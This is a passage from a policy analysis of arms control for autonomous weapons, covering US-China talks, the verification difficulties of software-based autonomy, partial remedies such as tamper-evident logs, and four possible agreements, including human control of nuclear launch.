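| Unstoppable, indiscriminate, self-teaching weapon that kills people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China joined the consensus on the much broader description in September but gave up little, because the description bans nothing and China can argue for a narrow prohibition within it.

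Negotiators could ask China to treat each of the last three characteristics as a separate ground for a ban. A weapon that nobody can stop would then be illegal even if it could tell a soldier from a civilian. This would test whether both China and the United States are serious about a ban. A drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its radio link cannot be stopped while the link is down. American negotiators would probably insist that a timer or a limited search area is enough to keep such a drone legal.

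### Voluntary promises

The United States has preferred commitments that are not legally binding, such as the Political Declaration on military AI, which the State Department published in November 2023. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Fifty-eight states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by late November 2024, and the Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026.

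A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its 2024 document in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China both declined, although the declaration wasn't binding. This is a bad sign for a treaty, since a government that won't endorse voluntary principles is unlikely to accept inspectors. But governments sometimes prefer a narrow deal with a rival to general principles that cover everyone.

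### The AI-incident channel with China

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which could be the start of such a deal. If an American drone lost its communications link and flew towards a Chinese ship, American officials could use it to tell China that nobody had ordered an attack. The message might be a lie, but Chinese officers could compare it with what the drone did next.

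To be useful, the channel would need officers on duty at both ends and a standard message giving the craft's position, the fault and whether anyone had ordered its movement. It would also have to work when relations are bad. In 2022 China suspended several kinds of military talks with the United States after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a prompt answer would probably come too late to stop automated weapons from firing back in the first two minutes, but it could still influence whether people then decide to send in more forces.

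### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Inspectors could verify compliance with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because missiles are large and take months to build. Limits on autonomy are harder to verify because autonomy is mostly software. Two drones from the same factory, with the same camera, processor and classifier, may differ only in a setting that determines whether they wait for an operator to approve each target.

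An inspector could ask to see the software, but would then have to confirm that the drone runs the version they were shown. Engineers can compare two programs by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But the drone's computer reports the hash, and a rigged computer could report the right one while running different software. A special chip could verify the software, but only if both countries trusted the chip's maker.

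Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose a country has 10,000 drones and secretly sets 200 of them to attack without approval. Inspectors who examine 100 drones chosen at random have about an 87% chance of finding at least one violator. That might be good enough for missiles. But a country that had obeyed the rule could send new software to all 10,000 drones the night after the inspectors left, so even an accurate inspection would provide almost no warning.

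Inspection would also expose secrets. If American inspectors could test a Chinese classifier, they would learn what it mistakes for a tank, and the United States could build decoys that exploit the error. China would learn the same from inspecting American drones. Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data, and most other governments with advanced weapons would probably also refuse to share them.

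A country can try to infer whether a rival's weapons are autonomous by watching them in battle. If 500 drones attack different vehicles within a minute and intelligence shows only 20 operators, people probably did not select every vehicle. A missing radio signal is weaker evidence, because some drones in Ukraine receive instructions through a fiber-optic cable, and a homing missile needs no signal after an operator has selected its target. Such evidence may reveal that a large fleet works autonomously, but only after the fleet has fought.

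### Partial remedies

Since inspectors can't confirm that a whole fleet needs human approval, negotiators might settle for checking something narrower.

| Remedy | What a country would reveal | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Logs examined after an incident | Sensor images, target scores and approval times for one attack | Claim the log was lost; let software record a false approval |
| Shared testing standards | Test methods and perhaps failure rates | Test one version and field another |
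| Limits on numbers or types | Fleet size and bases | Hide small drones; call a military craft civilian |
| Physical lock on the weapon | The design of the lock | Add a device that supplies the approval code |

Logs would be most useful after a disputed strike. To keep a government from rewriting a log undetected, each drone could regularly send a neutral organization a fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing about the contents. If the government later hands over the log of one attack, investigators can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the log since, while the other logs stay secret.

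This would not help if the drone recorded something false, and a jammed drone could not send a fingerprint. An agreement could count every missing log against the country that launched the drone, but countries will lose some logs without cheating because explosions destroy computers. If a country's drones lost logs more often in combat than similar drones do in exercises, that would be better evidence of cheating than any single missing log.

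The December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had much weaker provisions. States would have investigated possible violations by their own forces through "effective internal mechanisms", and the draft gave other states no right to see the logs or the findings.

Shared testing standards need less verification, because a country benefits from testing its own weapons even if its rival cheats. American and Chinese engineers could agree on how to test whether a drone stops at the edge of its search area without exchanging software. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in September could begin with test methods like this. A country could still test carefully and then field a weapon that attacks without human approval, so the standards would reduce accidents more than limit autonomy.

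Numerical limits work best for weapons that satellites can see. An uncrewed warship 50 meters long is hard to hide, but a warehouse can hold thousands of small drones and a civilian factory can make more. Numerical limits also have to cover remotely piloted drones, because satellites can't distinguish them from autonomous ones. A country might accept such a limit on large missile-carrying boats but is unlikely to accept one that covers all small drones.

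A physical lock would keep the warhead unarmed until an operator sent a new code for each attack. Inspectors could study the lock without seeing the classifier. But jamming would block the code and leave the weapon unarmed. Militaries want autonomous weapons largely because they work without a communications link, so few would fit this lock to the drones that matter most.

### Four possible agreements

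Past arms control limits lasted longer when states wanted them, it was clear what was banned, forces could obey them in war, others could see violations, and few states had to agree. Four possible agreements differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Agreement | Do major powers want it? | Is the line clear? | Can forces obey in war? | Can others check? | Who must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
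| Ban on all autonomous weapons | No | Only with exceptions | Hard under jamming | Barely | Many states |
| Ban on those that target people | No sign of it yet | Fairly | Yes, at some cost | Barely | Many states |
| Rules for incidents between uncrewed craft | Possibly | Yes | Mainly useful before a war | Yes | Two, to begin with |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Mostly | For the final decision | Yes | No | Nine nuclear-armed states |

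**A general ban** looks like the weakest of the four options. About 30 countries and 165 organizations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the September description, a total ban would cover ships' guns that have been in service for decades. States rarely give up weapons they already depend on, so negotiators would need exceptions. Each exception would make the ban's scope less clear without making compliance easier to verify. A ban would also be most demanding for the countries that expect the heaviest jamming.

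**A ban on weapons that target people.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely resembles the definition in the mine ban treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk. It also fears that police or criminals could use them. The UN human rights office raised a similar concern about armed groups and criminal organizations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could keep some manufacturers from selling the weapons.

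The Red Cross would add a second rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets, and the Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers but has gone back to carrying passengers. The second rule also closes a gap in the first. Without it, an army could program a drone to attack motorcycles and claim to be targeting vehicles when it meant to kill the riders.

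This ban would limit military operations more in some theaters than in others. In a war over Taiwan, American drones would mostly attack ships, missile launchers and vehicles, so the United States could give up autonomous attacks on people with fairly little loss of military capability. Ukraine would lose more because it faces Russian infantry assaults. American policy already treats people as a special case, since supervised defensive weapons lose their exemption from senior review if they select people as targets.

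Enforcement would be difficult even on the battlefield. An army can tell when it has been attacked with gas, but soldiers who survive a drone attack usually cannot tell whether a person or software chose them as targets. The attack alone would not prove a violation, because remotely piloted drones that kill soldiers would stay legal. Captured drones might contain a classifier trained to recognize people, but an operator could be using it for advice. Without clear evidence of a violation, the fear of retaliation would do much less to enforce this ban than it did to prevent gas attacks in the Second World War.

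The United States and China could agree that their uncrewed boats and aircraft will keep a set distance apart, identify themselves as uncrewed and broadcast a warning when they lose contact with their operators. A craft that has lost contact could return home by a route that avoids the other country's vessels. Each rule would address a step in the imaginary battle near the reef, which began when a drone flew straight at a boat. The rules would also reveal little, because both navies can already see where the other's craft are.

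The two countries could build on the non-binding rules they adopted in 2014 and 2015 for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Violations of similar rules for uncrewed craft would be visible, and the craft carry cameras that could document them. A country could disguise an attack as a lost control link, so the rules could not require a captain to ignore an approaching drone. But if a country did this repeatedly, the other would stop believing its genuine warnings. The rules would not shrink either fleet and would do little once a war had begun, but of the four, they have the best chance of changing what forces do.

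**Human control of nuclear launch.** The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China and the United States made a similar statement together in 2024. Extending the promise to all nine nuclear-armed states would require little sacrifice from most leaders, since few want a machine to make that decision. Russia has made no comparable public promise, and its nuclear-armed underwater drone would make it harder to define what such a promise covers.

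Nobody could verify such a promise by inspecting command software, which is among any country's best-protected secrets. The promise would hold mainly because leaders want to keep it, so it would probably change little by itself. An agreement would be more valuable if it required a second, independent source to confirm any software warning of an attack before the warning reached a leader. Compliance would be just as hard to verify, but each country would be safer following this rule even if the others did not.

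### What US rules add to negotiations

American negotiators can offer the Directive's limits on time and area, its testing requirements and its senior review as a model that a major military already uses. This makes it harder to object that such rules are impractical. The United States could also accept similar international requirements with little extra burden, and its negotiators could trade that acceptance for limits they care about more.

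Other governments have little reason to make concessions in return for a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite in weeks. A statute would be more convincing, and published figures on how many weapons the Pentagon has reviewed and refused would also help. If the revised Directive removed senior review, American diplomats would have trouble asking China to require it.

Domestic limits can also weaken a country's negotiating position, because it can't offer to give up something it has already given up. In the 1980s the United States deployed new missiles in Europe while it negotiated, and the Soviet Union later agreed that both sides would eliminate missiles of that class. Supporters of faster fielding can reasonably cite this case for building autonomous weapons now and bargaining later. The case is less persuasive for drones, because the missile deal depended on inspectors who could watch the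 missiles being destroyed, and nobody can confirm in the same way that a rival has deleted software.

The bargaining argument also applies only to limits that help a rival. Testing a drone properly doesn't give China anything, so the United States loses no bargaining chip by doing it. Giving up all drones that can finish an attack under jamming would be a concession, and making it alone would be risky because China could jam the remaining drones and keep using its own autonomous ones.

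Even a smaller limit can be dangerous if an enemy knows exactly how it works. If American boats always waited for human approval before shooting back, an attacker would try to cut their communications links first. The Pentagon could publish the general rule and keep secret how long a boat waits or when a commander may change its settings. It could also let the boats shoot down incoming missiles automatically while requiring human approval for an attack on the ship that fired them.
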